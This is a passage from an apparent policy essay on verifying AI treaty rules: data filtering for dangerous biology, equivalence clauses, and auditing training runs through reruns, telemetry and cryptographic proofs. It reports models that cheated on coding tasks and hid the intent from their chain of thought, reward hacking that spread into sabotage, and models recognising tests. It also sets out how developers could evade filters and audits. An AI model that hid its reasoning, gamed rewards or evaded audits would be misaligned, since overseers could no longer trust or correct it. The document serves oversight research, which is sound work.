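A sample of 4,000 is large enough for this purpose, however big the dataset. If 5 per cent of the data were bad, an assessor would expect to find about 200 bad items, and the chance of finding no more than the permitted 160 would be roughly one in 500. But a pass rate is better suited to content that is common on the internet than to rare, dangerous content. In a dataset the size of the one behind the largest K2-Horizon model, 4 per cent is about 600 billion tokens, so the dataset could pass even if it contained every dangerous biology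 paper ever written. If one document in a million described how to make a weapon, a sample of 4,000 would have a 0.4 per cent chance of including one.

The software check has a different weakness. The appendix doesn't require the assessor to use a different keyword list from the provider's. If both use the same list, the data will pass almost perfectly, because the provider has already removed everything that matches it.

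Assessors also review at least a tenth of the records on data sources to confirm that the provider rejected sources above the 5 per cent limit. They look for timestamps and source information on at least 1,000 items of data that the provider collected itself. An inspector from another country could repeat all these steps and reach the same result. However, the American translators of the State Administration for Market Regulation's text are unsure how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

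The EU gives developers much more choice. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign must adopt "appropriate" safety measures that are robust enough to withstand attempts to defeat them. The Code gives eight examples, beginning with filtering training data, but developers can choose others.

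A company must describe all its safety measures to the EU's AI Office, explain why they are sufficient, and state their limitations. It must also compare the model's risks with and without the measures, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official can therefore check whether the report is complete and whether the measures exist. But a developer that filters nothing hasn't broken the Code if its other measures are appropriate. In Kaplow's terms, the requirement for appropriate measures is a standard, and two rival governments would probably disagree about what it requires.

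The same document is stricter about computer security. It lists specific protections, and a company that departs from some of them must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it in its report. This may be because security engineers have had decades to agree on basic protections, while AI safety researchers have agreed on much less.

### Emission limits and equivalents at sea

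European pollution law shows how rules can rely on a known technique without requiring anyone to use it. Under the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, governments, companies and environmental groups exchange data on what factories achieve with the "best available techniques", the most effective methods that an industry can use at a reasonable cost. Commission staff in Seville compile the data into a reference document for each industry. Governments then vote on its conclusions, which describe the techniques and give the range of emissions that factories achieve with them.

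Local authorities use those ranges to set the limits in each factory's permit, "without prescribing the use of any technique or specific technology". For example, the 2017 conclusions gave existing large boilers that burn pulverised coal a range of 65 to 150 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre of exhaust, averaged over a year. An operator could change the burners, add a catalyst or use a new method, and in each case the inspector would check emissions by reading an instrument in the chimney.

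The system is slow. The Commission aims to revise each document within eight years, and existing plants then have four years to comply. The document on large power plants came out in 2006, its replacement followed in 2017, and existing plants had until August 2021 to comply. Earlier in 2021, a court annulled the 2017 conclusions because the Commission had used the wrong voting rules, but left them in force until the Commission could adopt them again. An AI agreement would need a much shorter cycle, but it could still separate the evidence about a technique from the obligation. For example, a technical body would measure what good filtering achieves and set a limit that developers could meet by any method.

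Ship safety law prescribes equipment but allows substitutes. The main treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, lets a government accept a different fitting or arrangement if trials or other evidence convince the government that it is "at least as effective" as the one required. The government must report the details of the substitute and any trials to the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, which circulates them to the other parties.

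The treaty on pollution from ships contains a similar equivalence clause, and shipowners have used it on a large scale. In 2020 the limit on sulphur in ships' fuel fell from 3.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Thousands of ships kept burning the cheaper, dirtier fuel and installed scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of the exhaust. Officials can test whether a scrubber is equivalent by comparing two gases in the exhaust:

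$$\frac{\text{SO}_2 \text{ (parts per million)}}{\text{CO}_2 \text{ (per cent)}} \le 21.7$$

Sulphur dioxide comes from the sulphur in the fuel and carbon dioxide from the carbon, so the ratio of the two gases shows how low in sulphur a fuel would need to be to produce the same exhaust without a scrubber. Many scrubbers discharge their dirty wash water into the sea, which Denmark banned in its territorial waters in July 2025. The scrubbers matched low-sulphur fuel on the ratio that the rule measured, but they moved some of the pollution from the air to the water.

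The country where a ship is registered decides whether a substitute is good enough. Owners can choose where to register, so a government that wants their business has a reason to be lenient. The conflict of interest would be worse under an AI agreement, where a government might be judging its own leading company. A joint technical body would be a safer judge.

That body would also need a measure as clear as the sulphur ratio. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might allow a project only after international approval of its safety case, a structured argument that the project is safe. But they used computation limits in their examples because they thought AI safety was not yet understood well enough. An application to use an equivalent method is in effect a small safety case, so it can succeed only where researchers already know how to measure the required method's benefit.

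### What filtering can do

Researchers have measured in some detail the benefit of filtering dangerous scientific knowledge out of training data. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe careful selection and filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a model after release. This durability matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Casper also helped lead the main experiment on such filtering.

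That experiment is from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and tried to filter out biology that could help someone develop a weapon. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. One version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. A milder version, used in the last 50 billion tokens of training, passed them to a classifier that restored many of the harmless ones. Even the version that used the most computation added less than 1 per cent to the total.

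The researchers tested the models with public questions on related but less sensitive biology, leaving out questions that a model could answer by spotting patterns in the answer choices. In a harder version of the test, the model scored each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would get about 25 per cent right in either version.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge |
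|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword list, then the milder filter at the end | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models scored at or barely above chance on the harder version and lost little general knowledge. Their main advantage was that they resisted fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge. They withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid one of those added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

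Filtering did not stop models from using information they were given. When the researchers gave the filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. No defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. A model with a search tool might therefore find and use the information that filtering removed, although a person with the same tool could find it without the model.

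O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. Facts about a virus appear in a small share of documents, but a model can learn rudeness from almost anywhere in its training data. Earlier experiments had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour, perhaps because they had not learned to recognise it. This is a problem for both sets of official rules, because the European Code's example concerns data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, and much of the Chinese list covers discrimination and incitement. Filtering can still reduce how often a model produces such content unprompted, but the evidence that it provides a lasting safeguard comes from filtering scientific knowledge.

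Two later experiments improved on the method, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

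Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, kept some of the removed documents and used them every 50 training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. With their largest model, of about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring its predictions up to an unfiltered model's level, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as many, but only about 0.01 per cent of the tokens used in pretraining. On medical exam questions, their method's advantage over Rathi and Radford's had also disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

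All these models are far smaller than frontier models, on which nobody has published a comparable test. Still, an obligation to "filter dangerous biology" would cover both a method with a factor of 30 and one with a factor of 7,000, so the wording would have to be more specific.

### Drafting a filtering requirement

An entry that an inspector could check might read as follows:

> Before using any text in a training run, the developer must score it with the classifier named in this annex and remove every passage that scores above the stated threshold. The classifier must catch at least 98 per cent of the documents on the listed biological subjects in a sealed set of labelled documents. The developer must keep a record of what it removed.

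The first sentence is precise enough that two inspectors with the same sample would get the same answer. An inspector can run the named classifier on a sample of the data that the developer kept, and any passage above the threshold is a breach. If one in every thousand passages the developer kept were above the threshold, a sample of 4,000 would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one. The words "any training run" also prohibit a developer from leaving the material out of pretraining and putting it back during midtraining or fine-tuning. However, the inspector needs proof that the sample comes from the data the developer used.

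The 98 per cent figure is harder to interpret. Two numbers describe a classifier's errors:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{target documents caught}}{\text{all target documents}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{target documents caught}}{\text{all documents flagged}}$$

The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98 per cent but a precision of 44 to 58 per cent, depending on the test set, so roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) treats the shortage of good labels at this scale as a critical weakness of filtering. It instead proposes confining unwanted knowledge to a part of the model that developers can later delete. That model would still be trained on the forbidden documents, so the draft entry would prohibit it.

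Recall also depends on the documents in the test set. Almost all the expert-labelled examples available to O'Brien and colleagues were scientific papers, so they had another model rewrite some as lectures, exams and news articles. Their training text was mostly English. A classifier could reach 98 per cent recall on such a set and miss the same facts in Russian, computer code or a scanned diagram.

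A compliant filter with 98 per cent recall would still miss 2 per cent of the documents on a listed subject. The pretraining data in *Deep Ignorance* had about 410 million documents. If one in a thousand covered a listed subject, the filter would miss about 8,200 of them, a third as many as the researchers later used to attack their models. Their results suggest that a small model learns little from that few documents, but larger models tend to learn more from each example. The entry also doesn't stop a developer from finding the best of the missed documents and repeating them a hundred times in the training data.

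A developer that wanted to comply in name only would probably start by rewriting text. Companies already use models to rephrase training data on a huge scale, as the K2 Team did. If the developer has the classifier, it can rephrase a forbidden passage, keeping the facts, until the score drops below the threshold. The parties could give the classifier only to inspectors, but then honest developers couldn't use it to clean their data. One compromise would be a public classifier for filtering and a secret one for spot checks, with some tolerance for disagreement between them.

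Negotiators could bargain over the threshold. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* rejected any text it gave a probability above 0.0105, which the researchers chose because it removed about 5 per cent of the data in the final stage. That figure has no biological basis, and each small increase would let a developer keep more text.

Storing removed documents for inspectors is dangerous because it creates a ready-made collection for anyone who wants to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty may be collecting good documents, since the public set of questions and papers they used cost more than $200,000 to make. They chose not to release what their filter removed. A developer could instead store digital fingerprints of the removed documents, which would let an inspector confirm that a particular document was removed without the developer keeping the text.

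Many of these gaps matter less if inspectors also test the finished model, as in the European emissions system. They could fine-tune a copy on a fixed amount of biological text and require its score to stay below a limit. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 17 hours on two chips, so such a test would need little computing power, at least for small models. It would catch a developer that rewrote forbidden text or repeated what the filter missed. It wouldn't reveal a second, unfiltered model that the developer kept for its own use, and an attacker might find a better method than the inspectors did.

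### When the advice changes

In 2023, process supervision would have been a good candidate for a rule requiring a safe way to train models to reason. It scores each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. That May, OpenAI researchers reported collecting about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to mathematical problems. They used these to train a model that scored solutions, then used it to choose the best of many attempts at each problem. It chose a correct solution for 78 per cent of the problems, compared with 72 per cent for a model trained only on final answers.

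The researchers also expected process supervision to be safer because it rewards a model for reasoning in ways that people approve of. Evidence and a plausible argument would have supported a rule that "developers must reward sound reasoning steps, not only correct answers."

In March 2025, another team at OpenAI reported the results of training a model against its own chain of thought. The model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and often wrote in its chain of thought that it intended to. When the researchers penalised those thoughts, the model stopped mentioning its plans but in many cases still cheated. They advised other developers not to put strong pressure on the chain of thought, and by that summer researchers from several companies were giving similar warnings. Governments that had adopted the 2023 rule would have been requiring a technique that safety researchers were now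 warning against.

The two findings don't directly contradict each other. The 2023 team judged whether steps in a proof were correct, while the 2025 team penalized bad intentions. The 2023 team also used its scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. But a rule about "sound reasoning steps" would have covered both cases and required developers to go well beyond what the 2023 experiment had tested.

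The opposite mistake is to write a sensible-looking rule that blocks a useful method, such as inoculation prompting. In October 2025, two groups of researchers reported that this method, which asks a model to behave badly during training, can make it behave better afterwards. In one demonstration, the training examples were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The researchers included an instruction to speak Spanish in every example, then removed it after training. The model still wrote in capitals but mostly answered in English. The instruction probably already accounted for the Spanish, so training did less to make it a general habit.

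The method also works on more serious behaviour. One of the groups trained models on programs written to pass a particular test and fail on everything else. When the training prompts explicitly asked for such programs, the models were less likely to write them later without being asked. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in realistic programming tasks then began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotage. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, even though they still cheated almost every time.

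Before those results, a ban on instructing a model to misbehave during training would have seemed uncontroversial. An inspector who found thousands of prompts asking for bad code would have reported a serious breach. The method has limits, since a model may still misbehave when a user gives it a similar instruction, and later research could find other problems with it. Even so, drafters could not have foreseen that the method would need an exemption from such a ban.

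Data filtering has a milder version of the same problem. The draft entry requires developers to remove flagged text before "any training run", so it would forbid Glarou and Jaggi's method, which trains on some of that text to make the model worse at it. *DETER* appeared in November 2026, only fifteen months after *Deep Ignorance*.

### Keeping a floor that can move

A required method can still be useful as a minimum standard, because no developer is then at a competitive disadvantage for being the only one to adopt the safeguard. For example, filtering training data takes little computation, but the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* also removed a lot of harmless biology text, and that loss would matter to a company that sells models to drug researchers.

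An equivalence clause would let better methods meet the floor. Glarou and Jaggi could show that their method makes fine-tuning attacks about twenty times as expensive as filtering does, with little loss of general ability, and a technical body could repeat the test. The European Commission's Code already encourages something similar by treating alternatives as candidates for wider adoption if they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. The body would also have to check whether the substitute made the model worse in some other respect, to avoid the scrubber problem.

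Regular reviews are also necessary, because an equivalence clause helps only a developer that has an alternative to offer. A developer that discovered in 2025 that process supervision was hiding its model's intentions would simply have wanted to stop using it. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the Commission for regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. Two years is quick by the standards of emissions law, but it would have been slow for process supervision. The warning about the method came less than two years after the recommendation to use it, and developers bound by a rule requiring it would have had to keep using it until the next review.

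The parties could deal with this by letting a developer suspend a required method once it has given the technical body evidence of harm. The body would then have a deadline to confirm or reject the suspension. Some developers would abuse this clause to escape an expensive duty, so the evidence would have to come from an experiment that the body could repeat. The Code's reporting duties could provide an early warning, since companies must describe the limitations of their safety measures and, in general terms, the techniques they intend to use over the next six months.

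The parties could also set an expiry date for each required method. The duty would lapse unless they renewed it, so no government could use a veto to keep an outdated method in force. But a government could then end a useful requirement by refusing to renew it. Expiry suits methods such as process supervision, which can do harm if the theory behind them is wrong. Filtering out a narrow set of biological facts is less likely to make a model more dangerous, so that requirement could reasonably stay in force until the parties agreed on a replacement.

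## Checking which techniques a training run used

Inspectors often can't tell from a finished model how a developer trained it, so they need evidence from the training run itself.

An audit has to establish whether the developer ran the code it declared and whether that code contains a listed technique. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what cryptography can do for AI and the reverse, makes a similar distinction. A secure computer can certify that a particular program produced a particular output, but somebody still has to judge whether it was the right program.

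Suppose a developer declares under MIRI's draft treaty that it will train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens with the AdamW optimizer. The run needs about 10²³ FLOP, which is between the treaty's two thresholds, so it may use only whitelisted techniques. Training takes 240,000 steps of 10 million tokens each. The developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 steps, which divides the run into 240 segments.

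### The declaration

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early design for such an audit. The developer keeps a "training transcript" containing the data in the order the model saw it, the checkpoints, and the settings, including the random seed (a number that determines the run's random choices). Inspectors could use an accurate transcript to work out the total computation, whether the data included code for cyberattacks, and what share of the steps used reinforcement learning.

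Before training starts, the developer gives the inspectors a cryptographic hash of its code and data. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the original, and it reveals nothing useful about the original. It proves that the developer had this code and data by a certain date, but the developer may have used something else in training.

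False accounts are easy to write. A developer could, for instance, present the finished weights as the starting point of the run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, make this harder by calculating the seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ r\big)$$

Here *H* is the hash function, each *d* is a document, the circles mean that the hashes are joined end to end, and *r* is a number the developer picks so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer changes one document, it gets a different seed and an unrelated order, so it can't adjust the data afterwards to fit weights it already has.

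The protocol from Choi and colleagues only works if the data exist before training begins. They state that it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own examples during training. This is a serious gap, because a ban on rewarding the chain of thought mostly applies to reinforcement learning.

### Logging the run

Shavit's design is also meant to detect undeclared runs. Built-in software on each chip copies part of the weights at random moments and stores a hash of the copy. Inspectors later choose chips at random, read the hashes, and ask the owner for the transcript of the training run that produced each one.

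If the inspectors visit every *T* days, the number of chips they must check each time is

$$s = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left(1-\frac{F}{aTN}\left(1-e^{-fT}\right)\right)}$$

where *p* is the chance they want of catching the run, *F* is the computation it used beyond the permitted amount, *a* is what one chip can do in a day, *N* is the number of chips the owner has, and *f* is how many copies a chip saves per day. The fraction *F*/*aTN* is the share of the owner's chips that the run occupied, and the last bracket is the chance that any one of those chips saved a copy.

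Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100 chips, with monthly visits and one copy per chip every ten days. A hidden run of 10²³ FLOP needs only about 39 chips for the month. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding it, inspectors would have to check about 6,300 chips on every visit. For a run a hundred times larger, they would need to check about 62. Random inspection is therefore practical for frontier models, but laborious for the medium-sized runs that the whitelist governs.

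In 2023 Shavit had no reliable way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate, and so expected to exempt some chips from logging. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since reported a classifier that distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second. Training is fairly easy to recognise because calculating the adjustments to the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the predictions. But when the researchers disguised training as other work, accuracy on the hardest cases ranged from 43 to 87 per cent.

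For the declared run, these readings can confirm that the chips were training for about as long as the developer stated. They contain no information about the code, so an inspector couldn't use them to check whether the optimizer was AdamW. The chips also need tamper-proof hardware to stop their owner from switching the readings off or replacing them with false ones.

MIRI describes another kind of log, made by a device that taps every cable into a data centre and sends hashes of the traffic elsewhere. Auditors can later request the same data from the owner and check that its hashes match. This would make it harder to get the results of a hidden run out of the data centre.

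### Rerunning parts of the run

The inspectors could repeat the whole run and compare the final weights, but this would cost as much as the original. As Choi and colleagues point out, a government that did this for every run would need as much computing power as all its developers combined. Inspectors can instead choose some segments, load the checkpoint at the start of each, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the developer's next checkpoint. The usual measure of the difference is

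$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

The numerator is the distance between the inspectors' weights and the developer's at the end of the segment. The denominator is roughly how far the weights moved during the segment.

Rerunning segments of the training gives the best evidence about technique of any step in the audit. If the developer declared AdamW but used Muon, a rerun with AdamW would produce different weights from the developer's. Inspectors wouldn't need to know which method the developer had used. Suppose it used an undeclared method in 24 of the 240 segments. Rerunning 20 segments chosen at random would catch this about 89 per cent of the time, using one-twelfth of the original run's compute. If the developer used the method in only one segment, the chance falls to one in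 twelve, although an unusually large jump in the weights might show inspectors where to look.

Rerunning an honest developer's training doesn't reproduce the results perfectly, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after adding each 4, and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest developer could hide some changes among them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't detect small changes to the weights, which might be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

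Later work has tried to remove the need for that tolerance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the developer supplies extra information that lets an auditor with a different type of chip reproduce the developer's rounding. The auditor retrains the model and, if the results differ, repeatedly halves the run to find the step where they diverge. For 240,000 steps this takes at most 18 comparisons. Since the auditor pays for a second training run, the method seems better suited to settling a dispute than to routine checks.

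Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that inspectors can reproduce inference exactly without slowing the model down. They need to know the chip type, the weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. In one test it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) had already listed six obstacles to reproducing inference exactly and a fairly simple way around each.

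Cankaya didn't test training, where some software adds partial results in the order they arrive. Other software adds them in a fixed order, and according to Cankaya, frontier developers already prefer it because it makes their work more stable and easier to reproduce. An agreement could require a fixed order. Compliance would be unusually easy to check, because inspectors could run the same segment of training twice and see whether the weights were identical.

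### Checking the data

Choi and colleagues also devised a cheaper test that inspectors can apply to every segment. A language model briefly remembers text it has just learned from, so it predicts that text better than similar text it hasn't seen. For a document *d* and weights *W*, the strength of this memory is

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d$$

where loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the model really learned from a document in segment 50, *M* should jump at checkpoint 50 and then fade. In experiments on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, the researchers could tell when a developer had left out even a small part of the data it declared. They sampled only 1 per cent of the documents, and the tests added about 1.3 per cent to the cost of training.

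The test can't find documents that the developer added secretly, because the inspectors don't know what to look for. Such an addition is how a developer would break a rule on filtering out dangerous biology. Rerunning a segment can reveal additions. When the researchers added 5 per cent of computer code to one segment, the result of the rerun differed measurably from the target. But they warn that their methods miss small additions, and the forbidden documents would be a tiny share of the data.

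The largest model in these experiments had a billion parameters. The memory effect grew stronger in larger models but weaker towards the end of training. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as an opening proposal that others should try to break. Three years later, Scher still judged that such methods needed more research before an agreement could use them.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

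For a rerun, the developer has to let inspectors use its data and weights, perhaps on an isolated computer that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It is a cryptographic technique for convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, describe how it applies to training. The developer publishes commitments, which like hashes fix the data and the weights without disclosing them, and then proves a statement of this form:

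> Algorithm A, applied to the data behind this commitment, produces the weights behind that one.

A developer would have a negligible chance of proving a false statement and no tolerance to exploit. Such proofs would be the strongest possible way to check whether the developer ran the declared code, but they take far too long to produce.

| System | What the proof covers | Size of model (parameters) | Time to produce the proof | Extra time for commitments |
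|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | One complete training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds | 218 seconds |
| zkLoRA (2025) | One fine-tuning step on one example | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds | 156–554 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The finished model's score on a test | 1.1–13 billion | 41–131 seconds | about 130 seconds per billion parameters |

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for Kaizen. At Kaizen's speed, proving 240,000 steps would take 6.7 years, and Kaizen's model was about 700 times smaller than the one in the declared run.

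Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, worked with much larger models by proving only a light form of fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional tables of numbers. Proving a fine-tuning run of 10,000 examples on the slowest of their models would still take about 93 days on one chip, if every example took as long as the one they measured, though several chips could presumably share the work. Inspectors' work would be much faster, since checking the proof of a step took under four seconds.

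Liang and colleagues save time by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to the model's weights, the inspectors then choose a test, and the developer proves what the model scored. The proving time doesn't depend on how long training took, though the reported times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, not measurements of a complete proof. This method could be very useful for an outcome-based rule, because a developer couldn't prepare the model for the test or submit a different model. But it provides no evidence about which techniques were used, although the paper's full title calls it a "proof of training".

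The systems that do prove training hide the data and the weights but normally treat the algorithm as public. This works for inspectors, who have to examine the algorithm anyway, but much less well for a company whose advantage over competitors is a secret training method. Balan and colleagues also found that existing tools couldn't fully verify how developers prepare their data, and that nobody had yet linked the proofs from raw data through to the finished model. If a developer used a banned filter to choose its training examples, the proof wouldn't cover that step, only later ones.

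### Comparing the finished model with the declaration

At the end of the run, the developer submits a hash of the final weights, and the inspectors confirm that it matches the last checkpoint. The inspectors also need to know that the developer later uses this model, not a version it merged with another model or fine-tuned after they left.

Cankaya's method is well suited to this, because running a finished model is inference. The inspectors take a random sample of the company's recorded answers, recompute them from the audited weights, and look for exact matches. If a share *q* of the records is false, the chance that *k* samples include at least one false record is

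$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If one record in a thousand is false, inspectors who check 3,200 samples have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If the company had fine-tuned the model after the audit, almost every answer would fail to match. The check covers only the answers the company records, so it would miss a second model the company ran in secret.

Scher also suggests a cruder comparison, testing whether the model is better than expected from its declared computation and methods. Researchers can't predict capabilities well enough for this to prove anything, and some models now recognise when they are being tested. A surprising result would still be a good reason to rerun more segments.

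### Deciding what the code does

If the developer passes all these checks, the inspectors can be fairly confident that the declared code produced the model, but they still have to decide whether that code contains a listed technique. Sometimes they can tell from the settings, which name the optimizer and give the number of layers. But a programmer can give any method any name, so the inspectors have to examine what the code does.

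Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, sets a mathematical limit on how far anyone can automate that judgement. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't. No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

The ban on rewarding the content of the chain of thought shows why. Let *x*, *c* and *y* again stand for the task, the chain of thought and the answer. Take any computer program *P*, and suppose a developer uses this reward:

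$$R(x,c,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P \text{ stops within } |c| \text{ steps and } c \text{ contains the word "hack"}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here |*c*| is the length of the chain of thought. If *P* runs forever, the reward is always 0 and the developer complies. If *P* eventually stops, a long enough chain of thought earns a reward of 1 if it contains the word and 0 if it doesn't, which is a breach. A checker that could judge every reward correctly could therefore determine whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program.

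The theorem is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds, because a checker can be right about most ordinary programs if it may sometimes answer "don't know". Real chains of thought also have a maximum length, so in principle a checker could try every possible text. But with the vocabulary of Gemma 3 1B, there are about 10⁵⁴¹⁸ texts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to try.

With a list of prohibited techniques, inspectors who passed unclear code would reward developers for writing obscure programs, and inspectors who rejected it might be banning legal code. With a list of approved techniques, developers must write code that the checker can understand, so inspectors can reject unclear code without accusing anyone of cheating.

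### A restricted format for training runs

An agreement with an approved list could also require developers to describe each monitored run in a restricted format. Developers would choose from a menu of approved components, such as layer types, optimizers and loss functions, and set numbers within permitted ranges. The technical body would have to study each component only once. Inspectors would then check a run by comparing names, hashes and numbers, so any two inspectors should always reach the same answer.

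Programmers already accept a similar restriction in the Linux operating system, which lets users load small programs into its core only if an automatic verifier can show that they are safe. The verifier also rejects some harmless programs, and programmers rewrite them.

A format can also control what information each component receives. If the reward component gets the task, the model's answer and its actions, but never the chain of thought, then changing only the reasoning can't change the reward. Inspectors don't need to understand the code inside the component, however complicated it is. If the parties want to allow penalties on the length of the reasoning, the format can pass on that length as a single number. Such a format would prevent accidents like those at Anthropic and OpenAI, in which reasoning reached the reward function or the graders.

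The format would have to cover data as well. Training on examples selected with a banned filter looks just like ordinary fine-tuning, so the programs that generate and select examples would need approval too. These programs are probably more varied than the training code. Some components, such as graders, would be models themselves. Nobody can read a grader's preferences from its code, so the list would have to identify the exact weights of each approved grader.

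Developers would object to the loss of speed and secrecy. Large runs depend on code that engineers have tuned for a particular chip, and the technical body would have to confirm that each tuned version does the same calculation as the approved one. A developer could supply a formal proof that they match, which a computer can check even if the proof was hard to find. Secrecy is harder to preserve, as it is with MIRI's whitelist. In principle a company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its program contains only approved components without revealing which ones, but it still couldn't use an unpublished method.

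### Using AI to review code

If developers may still write ordinary code, someone has to read it, and a large company produces far more code than a team of inspectors could read. Scher's June 2026 catalogue of ways to verify restrictions on AI research contains 28 mechanisms in four groups.

| What the mechanisms target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants |
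| Declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review, resident auditors, record-keeping |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training for novel methods, monitoring what people ask models to do |
| The spread of dangerous resources | 3 | Keeping algorithms and powerful models secret |

Scher gives AI-assisted code review the highest priority among the mechanisms for declared organisations. An AI model would screen all of an organisation's research and production code, and possibly its experiment logs and documents. It would report only findings relevant to compliance, such as a new training algorithm, so human inspectors wouldn't see the organisation's other secrets. Programmers already use similar tools to look for bugs and security flaws.

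Scher says one difficulty is proving to outsiders that the right review took place every time. Another is trusting the reviewer, which must be skilled enough, must not be fooled by a developer's misleading text, and must not be trying to sabotage the inspection. False alarms could also be a burden. If a company made 10,000 code changes in a day and the reviewer wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, inspectors would have to look into 100 innocent changes.

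Reviewing a training run for novel methods is a narrower job, and it could also help fill MIRI's whitelist. The reviewer can flag a method because it is unfamiliar, without working out what it does. In that respect the check works like an approved list without a restricted format.

Governments might still disagree about the outcome of an AI review. Two AI reviewers could easily disagree about whether a modified optimizer is new, whereas two inspectors who rerun the same training segment should get nearly the same numbers. The parties could agree on a single reviewer, but if developers could test their code on it beforehand, they could revise the code until it passed, as they could with a public data filter. An AI review is probably more useful for choosing which runs people should examine than for deciding whether a government has broken the agreement.

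### Data centres that nobody declared

All of this checking requires a declaration, or at least chips that the inspectors know about. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. A covert project could use one to run AI models that devise new training methods and write the code, and to test those methods. For now, such a project also needs experts, who are rare and might reveal it, but it will need only the chips once AI systems can do most of the research.

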